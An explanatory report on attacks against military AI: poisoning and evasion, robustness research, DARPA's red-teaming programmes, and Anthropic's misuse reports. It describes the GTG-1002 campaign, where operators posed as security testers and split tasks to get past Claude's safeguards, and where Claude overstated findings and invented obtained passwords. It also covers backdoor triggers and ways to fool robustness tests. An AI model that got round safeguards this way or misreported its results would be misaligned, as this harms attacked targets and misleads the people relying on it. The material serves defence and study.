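The last column follows from the same arithmetic. When the true level rises steadily, the average falls behind until 5% of the gap equals the rise per report. With a rise of 0.1 per report, the gap settles at 2 units. If the level rises any faster, the software eventually starts rejecting true reports. The attacker also moves the average at this maximum rate, so any setting that slows the attack equally slows the software's ability to follow real changes.

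Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved a general version of this for software that detects intrusions into computer networks. They also considered a system that never discards old reports, so that each new report counts for less than the one before. If it starts with 20 reports and the same limit of 2 units, an attacker needs at least about 2,900 reports to shift the average by 10, or about four months' worth at one an hour. But by then, a new report moves the average by only about 0.03% of the difference between them, so the system has almost stopped adapting.

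Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reached a similar result for more complex models that learn from one batch of data after another. They studied methods that penalise a model for moving far from its previous state, which resembles taking small steps. If an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed share of the batches and pushes in a consistent direction, in some cases no such method can guarantee that the model will converge on the right answer, because the poison is statistically indistinguishable from a real change.

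Hu and Duan did find defences with guarantees against more limited attackers. These cover an attacker who poisons only a limited number of batches, however badly, and one who poisons many batches with limited random noise that averages out to zero. They don't cover the enemy in the radio example, who pushes a little in the same direction every hour. The theorem describes a worst case in which the attacker knows the model's current state, so real attacks will often be less effective. Still, research on defences lags behind research on attacks. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes several new attacks on models of this kind, but finds that researchers had proposed defences only against backdoors.

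### What each defence costs

**Limits per source.** A force can cap the share of updates that any one source supplies. Suppose a tenth of the reports are false and the rest are honest readings of about 20. Each false report raises the average by 0.1, and each of the nine honest reports that follow closes 5% of the gap between the average and 20. The average therefore settles about 0.22 units too high. Kloft and Laskov proved that limiting the share of false reports limits how far the average can shift, assuming the system goes on accepting honest reports. By their formula, shifting the average by 10 units would require five-sixths of all reports to be false.

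The cap also limits an uncompromised sensor when it is the only one with a view of the road. The cap fails if one enemy can pose as many sources. A limit per website, for example, would treat the Pravda network as 150 or more separate sources, even though its sites republish much of the same material. The cap is useless in the radio example because the receivers are all uncompromised and the enemy controls what they measure.

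**Trusted reference sets.** After each update, developers can test the model on a set of examples that people have verified. In the radio example, the software could refuse to let the average move more than 5 units from a level that analysts had confirmed. This limit would stop the attacker at 25, but it would also stop the average from following the new division to 30. Someone has to keep verifying the reference as conditions change, or it will go out of date like the database entry for the school in Minab. A reference set is also unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, which is why testing for backdoors is a separate research field.

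**Delayed updates.** The software could hold every report for two days before learning from it. This only delays the attack's success by two days unless other evidence, such as a prisoner's account or a satellite picture, arrives in the meantime. The model is also always two days behind, which may be acceptable for learning the enemy's usual radio habits but useless for learning the colour of this week's camouflage.

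**Rollback.** A force that saves copies of a model can restore one from before the attack, if it knows when the attack began. Suppose analysts discover the radio deception after 100 hours and have copies from the last three days. The oldest copy dates from hour 28, when the average had already reached 22.8. Restoring it would undo most of the damage, but would also discard everything the system had learned from honest data since then. According to Hu and Duan, when an update changes a model a lot, the defender also can't tell whether poisoned data is corrupting a good model or honest data is correcting a corrupted one.

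**Human review.** An analyst who looked at each radio report separately would see a reading 2 units above average and have no reason to object. The attack shows up only on a chart of the whole week, as a steady climb with every reading just inside the limit. Reviewing trends therefore makes more sense than reviewing individual reports, and it takes far less of people's time. The enemy can add some quiet hours to make the climb less regular, but this also slows it. As with the drop in the truck count, the chart can't show the cause, so the analyst still needs evidence from another source.

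## What adversarial-robustness research has and has not shown

Defences against poisoning mostly slow an attacker down. Researchers who study evasion have tried to go further and build a model that keeps working however someone alters its input. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when someone chooses inputs to defeat it. Every robustness result depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Researchers can prove or measure much under a narrow threat model, but a real enemy may not match its assumptions.

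### Training on the worst input

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal numbers, w, so that its average loss on the training images is as small as possible. Adversarial training makes each image as hard as it can first:

minimise over w the average of [ max L(f(x + d), y) ], subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem described earlier for adversarial examples, where d is the change to the image x and L is the loss. For each batch of images, the training program searches for the changes that most increase L for the current model, then adjusts w so that the model labels the altered images correctly. It repeats this many times because the adjusted model is vulnerable to new changes. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times the usual computation.

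In the toy model with 10,000 pixel weights of ±0.01, changing every pixel by one brightness step lowered the truck's score from 60 to −40. Suppose adversarial training keeps the weights of the 1,000 most informative pixels and sets the rest to zero. The truck now scores 30, and the same attack lowers that only to 20, so the model still labels it "truck". But the model no longer uses the weak evidence in the other 9,000 pixels, which might have helped it recognise a truck in fog. This is one reason adversarially trained models tend to do somewhat worse on ordinary images.

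Adversarial training protects a model against the kind of change its developers included in the training. A model that can withstand small changes in brightness may still miss a truck under a net. Developers can also train on pictures of netted trucks, but only if they anticipate the use of nets.

### Certified defences

Adversarial training gives no proof of robustness, because its search for harmful changes to an image may have missed the worst one. A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's label for a particular image.

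The best-known method is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. The most common label becomes the output. A small change to the original image barely alters the overall mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The label is safe against any change smaller than the certified radius:

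R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

- R is the certified radius. To find the size of a change, square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root.
- s is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.
- pA is the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the most common label, or a cautious lower estimate of it.
- pB is the probability of the second most common label, or a cautious upper estimate.
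- z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.99) is about 2.33.

With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

An enemy might stick a patch on the truck that fills 50 × 50 pixels of the image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the patch covers 7,500 values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, the size of the change is √(7,500 × 0.5²), or about 43. That is 37 times the certified radius, so the guarantee does not cover the patch. It would cover the same change to one pixel (size 0.87) but not to two (1.22). To certify the whole patch with the same probabilities, the developers would have to raise s to about 19. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide the picture.

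Smoothing is also slow. The software has to estimate pA by sampling, and even if the model labels every noisy copy "truck", it takes 299 copies to establish with 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. At 30 frames a second, that means running the model about 9,000 times a second, which is a lot of computation for a small drone.

Other certificates are designed for patches. One approach cuts the image into narrow overlapping strips, has the model classify each strip separately, and counts each result as a vote. Suppose an image is 200 pixels wide and a 20-pixel strip starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 50 pixels wide then touches 69 of the 200 strips. At worst it turns 69 votes for "truck" into votes for "bush", which shifts the margin by 138. If "truck" wins by 170 votes to 30, no patch of that width can change the result. However, the model has to recognise a truck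 from strips a tenth of the image wide, and the proof fails if the enemy uses a wider patch or two patches far apart.

All these certificates guarantee that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a model labels an inflatable decoy as a real tank, smoothing may certify that label.

### What the best models score

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Its main test uses tiny images in ten categories and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A harder version has 100 categories. The table gives the top-ranked model's scores on each version.

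| Test | Date of the list | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten categories | 2 April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 100 categories | 3 April 2026 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The attacker can turn about 21% of the model's correct labels into wrong ones in the ten-category test, and about 43% with 100 categories. A person would hardly notice most of the attacker's changes to the inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, called the gap between people and machines "astonishingly large", since attackers could often reduce models with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. The best models now do far better than guessing when attacked, but they are still less robust than people.

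Progress at the top of the lists has been slow. The leading model on the ten-category list dates from a 2024 conference paper, and the leader on the other list dates from 2023. This may be partly because many researchers have moved on to language models. The leaders also needed a great deal of data. According to RobustBench, the ten-category model trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. An army with only a few hundred pictures of a new enemy vehicle could generate synthetic ones too, but they would repeat any flaws in the real ones.

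These percentages don't measure how often a drone would miss a truck. The attacker in the test knows the model and edits the image file directly, while on a battlefield, most of the enemy's options involve changing the scene in front of the camera.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers test a new defence against known attacks. A defence can pass these tests by making adversarial examples harder for those attacks to find, without reducing how many exist.

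Suppose a developer protects the toy model by rounding every pixel's brightness to the nearest ten. Standard attack software calculates how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Rounding removes tiny changes, so the calculated response is zero everywhere and doesn't show whether to brighten or darken a pixel. The attack fails, which makes the defence look excellent.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it, work out the directions from the original weights, and change every pixel by one step as before. If brightness values are evenly spread, about one pixel in ten crosses a rounding boundary. Each of these 1,000 pixels changes by 10 after rounding and lowers the score by 0.1, so the total drop is 100, the same as without the defence.

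MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that removes small variations in the signals inside a trained model, followed a similar pattern on the RobustBench leaderboard. Adding it to the leading ten-category model appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack designed around the defence, using a smooth approximation in place of its non-smooth step, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the model's score without MeanSparse. On the 100-category list, accuracy appeared to rise from 42.66% to 44.78%, but fell to 42.25% under this kind of attack.

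Published defences are often less robust than first reported. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, reports that a large study found lower robustness scores with AutoAttack than the original publications had for almost all the defences it covered. Because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, the paper also invites others to submit results from attacks tailored to each defence. Outsiders who tried harder have often broken even defences whose developers had tried to test them with tailored attacks.

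An army that buys a detection model because it passed a test of 50 known attacks could still be vulnerable to a new one. The enemy may study the model for months and needs to find only one attack that works. But it needs feedback to adapt. A researcher can try thousands of altered images in an hour and see the model's output for each, while an enemy that paints a truck may learn whether the paint worked only when a missile arrives. Even then, the enemy can't be sure whether the model, a person or a radar found the truck.

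### The argument that the field is going backwards

In *Position*, an opinion paper by researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that after a decade of work, even the simple problem of defending against small image changes remains largely unsolved. They think the security problems of language models are even harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on an image model has a clear definition of success: the change to the image stays within the limit and the model gives the wrong label. Success is less clear with a language model, because the attacker may write anything and researchers often ask whether the answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition. In the earlier example, a summary of road reports leaves out the trucks. This was a successful attack if a hidden instruction caused the omission, but if the model treated the trucks as unimportant,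 it was a poor summary or perhaps a reasonable one.

Finding the worst-case input is also harder for language models than for image models. Attack software can adjust an image's pixels gradually and measure the effect, but it can't adjust text the same way because there is no word halfway between "advance" and "retreat". Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do. Adversarial training needs an automatic search for the worst input, so developers mostly train language models against attacks they already know instead.

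Tests of adversarial robustness can be unreliable. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but the judge makes mistakes and may itself be vulnerable to attack. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same attacks the judge misses. A model can also look secure by refusing every request, which makes it useless. Companies update their models without announcing it, so a test may be impossible to repeat a month later.

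One objection that Rando and colleagues consider is that research only looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that this might explain the shift, but reply that people who can't solve a small, well-defined problem have little hope with a large, vague one. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors. They think this may be true of typical attacks but see barely any improvement in the worst case. The difference matters to an army because accidents resemble typical inputs, while an enemy looks for the worst one. A third objection is that many layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. They agree that such layers have protected users, but complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, and military systems are more secret than most.

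The paper supports its case with examples rather than measurements, and it may be too pessimistic in places. For instance, it argues that rigorous experiments on poisoning leading models are infeasible because each training run can cost millions of dollars. Rando later helped lead the study of 250 poisoned documents, which got a clear result by using smaller models and, as the paper advises, choosing a narrow, measurable goal.

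### Do laboratory results apply in the field?

An officer might doubt that any of this matters to a drone above a muddy road. The argument would go like this:

1. Laboratory tests use a fixed collection of data, while battlefield data keeps changing.
2. They allow only small changes to the input, while an enemy can make large ones.
3. They give the attacker a copy of the model, which an enemy seldom has.
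4. They leave out jamming and other electronic warfare.
5. Results from conditions this different don't predict what will happen in the field.

Therefore, laboratory results are a poor guide to how AI will perform against an enemy.

Changing data and an unfamiliar model should make attacks less effective than they are in the laboratory, but large changes and jamming should make them more effective. So even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show whether the published figures are too high or too low.

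Research on adversarial robustness has largely assumed fixed data. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for bids from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lists conditions that most earlier work ignores, including weather, light, and changes in distance and angle as the camera and target move. All of these can spoil a pattern designed to fool an AI model, as RAND found with its patches on a Jeep. Retraining the model can also spoil a pattern. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that the software from RACER, a DARPA programme on off-road driving, can adapt to new terrain in roughly a day, while earlier vehicles often needed weeks. An enemy who spent a month designing a pattern might therefore find that the model had changed in the meantime.

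But change is a problem for the defender too. A model that proved robust on last month's images may not be robust on this month's, and nobody will have had time to repeat the tests. Frequent retraining also gives the enemy more chances to poison the model, as in the example of the running average.

Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. If a model fails when someone alters an image imperceptibly, there is little reason to trust it against larger alterations. This argument is good if the enemy has broken into the video feed. It is less convincing if the enemy only has paint and nets, because a distant camera would blur very fine changes away. A model's score on RobustBench, which tests small changes, may therefore not show how well it recognises painted or netted trucks.

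RAND's small experiment suggests that keeping a model secret gives it little protection, since attackers who knew nothing about the model did nearly as much damage as those with an exact copy. Secrecy also tends to wear off during a war, because the enemy may shoot down a drone and recover the model from its computer, or steal a copy from a network.

The premise that there is no electronic warfare is the hardest to assess, because so little research has tested it. Jamming can make an attack on a model unnecessary, but it can also make one easier. If jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the model has to identify targets alone, and an adversarial patch that a person would have noticed may then be enough to fool it. Bastian (2025) states in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, that no work has combined physical,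 cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the model.

In its call for bids, DARPA treats the results of earlier research as an upper limit on how effective attacks could be in practice. That is reasonable for single attacks tested with a copy of the model and full control of its input, since a real enemy would have less access to the model and less control over the input. The research doesn't support the same limit for combined attacks, which it did not measure.

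The argument therefore gives good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but much less reason to think that the weaknesses disappear outdoors. Finding out how serious they are requires attacking real systems in realistic conditions.

### GARD and TrojAI

Two American programmes helped make such tests possible. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD, ran from about 2020 to 2024 and dealt mainly with evasion. Its researchers built shared tools, including Armory, a platform for testing one team's attacks against another team's defences under the same conditions. This addressed developers' habit of choosing the attacks for their own tests. GARD also supported APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Keeping the attacks working in uncontrolled settings proved hard, but the patches still sometimes made models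 detect objects that were not there. Several methods could also flag the patches as unusual. GARD did not produce a defence that works against every kind of deception.

TrojAI, which the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA started in 2019, focused on detecting backdoors. Organisers gave teams large sets of trained models, and the teams had to find the ones in which an attacker had planted a hidden trigger. Two approaches proved useful. One searches for a small change that pushes many different images towards the same label. Getting a clean model to label trucks, tanks and buses all as "bush" usually takes a large change, while a small white mark might be enough in a backdoored model. The other examines the model's internal numbers for patterns that backdoors tend to leave.

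Both approaches can find backdoors that ordinary accuracy tests miss. But the teams could practise on many similar models already labelled as clean or backdoored. A military buyer may receive one large model from a contractor, with no clean version for comparison and no idea what kind of trigger to look for. A search for small marks, for example, could overlook a backdoor that responds to a certain combination of vehicles.

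### SABER

DARPA's SABER programme is an attempt to attack military AI in the field. DARPA's *SABER* states that researchers usually test attacks under much tighter control than a battlefield allows and that nobody has demonstrated them in practice in operational settings, so the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme's manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, says the main gap is in understanding how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

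SABER aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model itself, and that an attacker could also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training data. SABER's red team may use any of these routes, as long as the attack works through the AI. For instance, it may break into a computer and alter what the vehicle's model receives, but it may not simply take over the steering.

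The plan has two exercises, each lasting nine months:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has to do | Drive itself across country to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| What the red team tries to do | Reduce its average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Planned sensors | Cameras, heat sensors, satellite navigation, lidar, radar and a vegetation measure | Cameras and possibly heat sensors |
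| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In three dimensions, approaching from any side |
| Planned location | West Coast | East Coast |

The vegetation measure compares reflected red and near-infrared light, which helps a vehicle tell a bush it can drive through from a rock. The ground vehicle should be harder to deceive in one respect, because the red team has more kinds of sensor to fool. But the drone's path is less predictable, so the red team will find it harder to put a patch where the camera will see it from the right angle.

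Each exercise has four experiments of about a week. The first sets a baseline with existing methods, and the later ones measure the red team's improvement. The call for bids says the team will receive no passwords, planted backdoors or copies of models in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of a model to almost none. This could show how much secrecy protects a model outdoors, which RAND's test on tiny pictures could not. DARPA also plans to test poisoned data, though it doesn't promise that the vehicle's developers will retrain on every piece of data the red team corrupts.

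#### How DARPA will score the red team

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with a single formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c reflect how much each matters and add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to be 40% above the baseline by the last experiment of each exercise.

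Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, takes half the maximum time and costs half the maximum amount. With equal weights, it scores 1/0.5, or 2. If the team cut both T and C to 0.29, the score would rise by about 40% even though the attack slowed the vehicle no further. Doing nothing, which takes no time and costs nothing, would score 3. The weights therefore have to favour performance heavily. With the performance weight a at 0.8 and the other two at 0.1, the original attack would still score 2, but doing nothing would score only 1.25.

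DARPA intends to set the weights to suit each exercise, so it can avoid this problem. Still, a reader who sees that the red team became 40% more effective also needs to know how much slower the vehicle went. The speeds and mission success rates will be more informative than the combined score.

#### What the exercises can show

Small numbers of trials will limit the conclusions. If the red team attacked 20 drone missions and every mission succeeded, the true failure rate under attack could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testing several levels of access, types of attack and kinds of weather leaves fewer trials for each combination. Even one successful attack, however, would show that the weakness exists outside the laboratory.

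SABER also leaves out much of what a system like Maven does. It covers models that interpret sensor data, such as the one that puts a box around a truck, but DARPA excludes language models, so the programme will provide no evidence about planted documents or a chatbot's false report on a ship's cargo. The programme does not develop defences either. According to the FAQ, the red team will share feedback with the developers, but making their systems more robust is outside SABER's scope.

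Some of the companies' publicity gives a different impression. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes a $3.9 million contract that, despite the article's title, pays for ways to attack and assess such systems. HigherGov, a site that collects federal contract records, lists the contract as lasting two years. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4.7 million in the same month, February 2026, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to lead work on physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The three contracts are worth up to about $12.6 million in total, and there may be others that DARPA or the winners have not publicised.

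No results from SABER were public as of early October 2026. DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. If the 24-month schedule began then, the red team would have held its baseline experiment with the ground vehicle in June and a second in August. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. DARPA chose systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, so some may be in service before the tests end.

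Even then, much may stay secret. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. These restrictions are understandable, because a detailed account of a successful attack would help an enemy repeat it. But they also mean that a lack of published failures will not be evidence that the systems withstood attack.

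## Raising the cost of using AI against military forces

Checked data and robust models help an armed force trust what it sees, but an enemy can still use its own AI model to study that force, often with public information. Although the defender usually can't reach that model, it can try to make the enemy's work slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed.

### An Iran-linked account

A recent example comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report that the company published on 10 September. Anthropic found that a user it linked to Iran had asked Claude to help develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. The user built a program with Claude's help and combined several kinds of public data:

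- names of American personnel, copied from the captions of public military photographs
- the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast through their transponders
- scripts for requesting commercial satellite images
- a list of public websites that reveal the navy's movements.

The results were what Anthropic calls "targeting handbooks" for identifying and tracking naval positions. The user also had Claude collect published research on security flaws in shipboard equipment.

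None of the listed data was secret, but combining it makes it more useful. A caption might connect a sailor to a ship, an identifier might let someone follow that ship, and a satellite picture might show whether it was still in port. An analyst could have made these connections by hand, but more slowly.

Anthropic banned the account, developed new ways to detect similar activity, and shared its findings with government authorities. The account had also been used to work on software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform. That makes a connection to the state more likely, although Anthropic didn't name an organisation.

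Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, notes that Anthropic did not identify the ships, bases or areas involved. Mint's *Anthropic reveals Iranian operators used Claude to gather intel* adds that Anthropic's report does not show whether anyone used the material in a successful attack. Anthropic also gave no accuracy figures for the handbooks, and it dated the work only to the period its whole report covers, December 2025 to August 2026, so the user may have started before the war.

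All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company can see what users ask its models, which outsiders can't, but it also has an interest in showing that its safeguards catch misuse. The press coverage, including *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026), repeats the report without independently confirming it.

### Intrusions run by AI

While the Iran-linked user collected public data, other groups have used AI to break into networks and take private data. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions.

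The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person took two to ten minutes to review and approve the work.

However, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time it had saved them.

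The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average and the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes results in which the best model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten.

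These figures are more independent than Anthropic's, but they come from tests under easy conditions. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI says the results don't show how models would perform against well-defended systems.

### When an attack pays

Whether any countermeasure deters an attacker depends on how much it changes what the attacker expects to gain. An attack pays if

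pB > C + qP

- p is the chance that it succeeds.
- B is the benefit to the attacker if it does.
- C is what the attack costs to carry out.
- q is the chance that someone punishes the attacker.
- P is the size of the penalty.

Suppose p = 0.5, B = 100, C = 5 and there is no punishment. The attacker expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 5, or 45. Raising C by 2 lowers the gain to 43, which would deter almost no one. Halving p lowers it to 20. To make the attack not worth trying, the defender would have to raise C tenfold, to 50, or cut p to 0.05.

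This assumes that the attacker has only one try, but an attacker with a cheap AI model can often try again. If each try is independent and the attacker continues until one works, it needs 1/p tries on average, so its expected gain is B − C/p.

| Situation | p | C | Gain from one try | Gain with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Cost rises by 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 43 | 86 |
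| Cost doubles | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Chance of success halves | 0.25 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Both | 0.25 | 10 | 15 | 60 |

With one try, halving p removes 25 and doubling C removes only 5. With unlimited tries, each removes 10. A defence that lowers p is therefore much more useful if it also stops the attacker from trying again, for instance by raising an alarm after the first failure. In AISI's test, a model that succeeds three times in ten would have a 66% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts. If the network's defenders shut it out after one failure, the chance would stay at 30%.

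AI makes it easier for attackers to try again after their tools are detected. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European targets. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. Detection used to be a real setback for such groups because they had to rebuild their tools by hand.

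A low C also lets an attacker accept poor odds. If "a handful" of successes in GTG-1002 meant five, the attacker succeeded against about one target in six. At those odds, with B = 100, an attempt is worthwhile if C is below about 17.

AI's share of C varies too. In a network intrusion, AI may carry out most of the steps. In a missile attack on a ship, finding the ship is a small expense compared with the missile, the launcher and the risk of losing both. Making the search fail would therefore affect the decision to fire, but making it somewhat more expensive would barely do so.

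The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody outside Iran knows what p or B would be for the naval handbooks. Attackers may also misjudge both values. The rule can still show which term a countermeasure changes, and by roughly how much.

### Publishing less location data

A navy can remove names and places from photo captions, delay pictures until a ship has left port, and limit what its ships broadcast. These measures are meant mainly to lower the chance that an attack hits a ship, because an enemy who doesn't know where the ship is will probably miss it.

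Cutting off one source may achieve little if others remain. Suppose three public sources each reveal a ship's position on half of all days, independently of each other. An enemy who watches all three can find the ship on 87.5% of days. Removing one source lowers that to 75%, and removing two lowers it to 50%. If finding the ship were worth 100 to the enemy and searching cost 5, the enemy's expected gain would fall from 82.5 to 70 and then to 45. Closing the last source would help most, but it may be an amateur ship-spotter's website that the navy doesn't control.

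Scattered information is less safe than it used to be. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that much of what protects people and facilities from targeting is the amount of analyst time it takes, rather than secrecy. In one of its tests, a typical file of simulated social media posts ran to about 37,000 words, which a person would need about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes. At those rates, 1,000 files would take a person about 2,500 hours to read and the model about 183 hours to assess, and several copies of the model could split the work.

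Another of the company's tests gives an idea of how much careful posting could help. Researchers gave six models a week of old, anonymised tweets from each of 1,697 people and asked where each person lived. At least one model reliably placed 135 of them within a kilometre of home. Of these:

- 95 had named places such as streets, venues or university buildings
- 17 gave themselves away through dialect, local events, sports teams and similar clues
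- 23 were probably lucky guesses.

A rule against naming places would have covered the largest group, about 70%. It would not have helped the 17, who may not have realised they were revealing anything. Anthropic tested its own and others' models on civilians in mostly urban areas, and notes that the test doesn't show how well a model could locate someone on a battlefield in near real time. The results suggest what soldiers should avoid posting, but not how much safer this would make them.

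Withholding new material helps more than deleting old material, which an enemy may already have copied. Leaked information also loses value at different speeds. A list of sailors' names may stay useful for years, while a destroyer's position may be useless within a day.

Withholding data also has drawbacks for the defender. A ship that stops broadcasting its position in a crowded strait risks a collision. Families and journalists also lose information they have good reason to want.

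### Delaying satellite images

Governments can ask or order satellite companies to delay selling images from a war zone, or to withhold them, as the US government reportedly did during the war with Iran.

The value of a delay depends on whether the target moves. A warship travelling at 20 knots covers about 37 km in an hour. In open sea, and if it could have gone in any direction, an old image leaves this much water to search:

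| Age of the image | Farthest the ship could be | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 km | 4,300 km² |
| 6 hours | 222 km | 155,000 km² |
| 24 hours | 889 km | 2.5 million km² |

Coastlines and shipping lanes shrink these areas, and an enemy may guess the ship's destination. Even so, a one-day delay makes a single image a poor guide to where to aim. The delay does almost nothing to protect an airfield, a fuel depot or a barracks, which will be in the same place when the image goes on sale.

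A delay can still protect a fixed site by hiding which aircraft are there today and by stopping the enemy from checking whether last night's missiles hit. An attacker who can't see the damage may waste a second salvo on a target already destroyed, or leave a working runway alone.

The measure fails if the enemy can buy images from a company in a country that doesn't cooperate, or get them from a friendly government with its own satellites. It also withholds images from outsiders who use them to expose fakes or investigate strikes like the one in Minab. A short delay limited to areas where ships are moving would preserve most of the benefit with less harm to the public.

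### Banning accounts

A ban raises C because the user needs a new email address, a new payment method and perhaps a new way to hide their location. For an organised group, the increase may be closer to 2 than to 45.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number doesn't show how many of the banned users returned, or how many others the company missed. Its September report describes an operator who regained access within days of a ban. The case involved a service that gave biology researchers covert access to Claude, but the same evasion would work for a military user.

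The speed of detection matters more than the number of bans. If an operator works for 10 days before each ban and needs 3 days to return, the operator is active for 10 days out of 13, or 77% of the time. If the company detects each new account after one day, the operator is active for only 1 day in 4, or 25% of the time. But if the operator keeps spare accounts ready and loses only an hour each time, even daily bans will hardly interrupt the work.

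A ban also comes after the user has received something. The Iran-linked user presumably kept the handbooks, and closing the account could not delete them.

The more valuable result of such an investigation may be what the company learns. If Anthropic told the authorities which captions and websites the user had relied on, the navy could change what it publishes. If it passed on the list of security flaws, crews could fix those first. Both would lower p, and they would still work if the user came back under another name. (Anthropic says that it shared intelligence, but not how detailed it was or what the government did with it.)

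If the company watched an account for another week, it would learn more about what the user wants, but the user would also get another week of help.

### Restricting chips and models

Governments can limit sales of the advanced chips that AI needs, and companies can limit who uses their best models.

Chip limits affect the training of new models most, because training takes far more computing power than running a finished model. A country with few advanced chips will find it slow and expensive to develop a leading model, or to run one for thousands of analysts. A small team that wants to collect ship data can probably do so with one well-equipped server and a model someone else has trained. The effect on C is therefore large for a national AI programme and small for a case like the naval handbooks.

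Restricting the strongest models wouldn't have prevented that case either. Anthropic says that, with one exception, the misuse in its report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos classes. The exception was an attempt at illicit distillation, or covertly collecting a model's answers to train another model.

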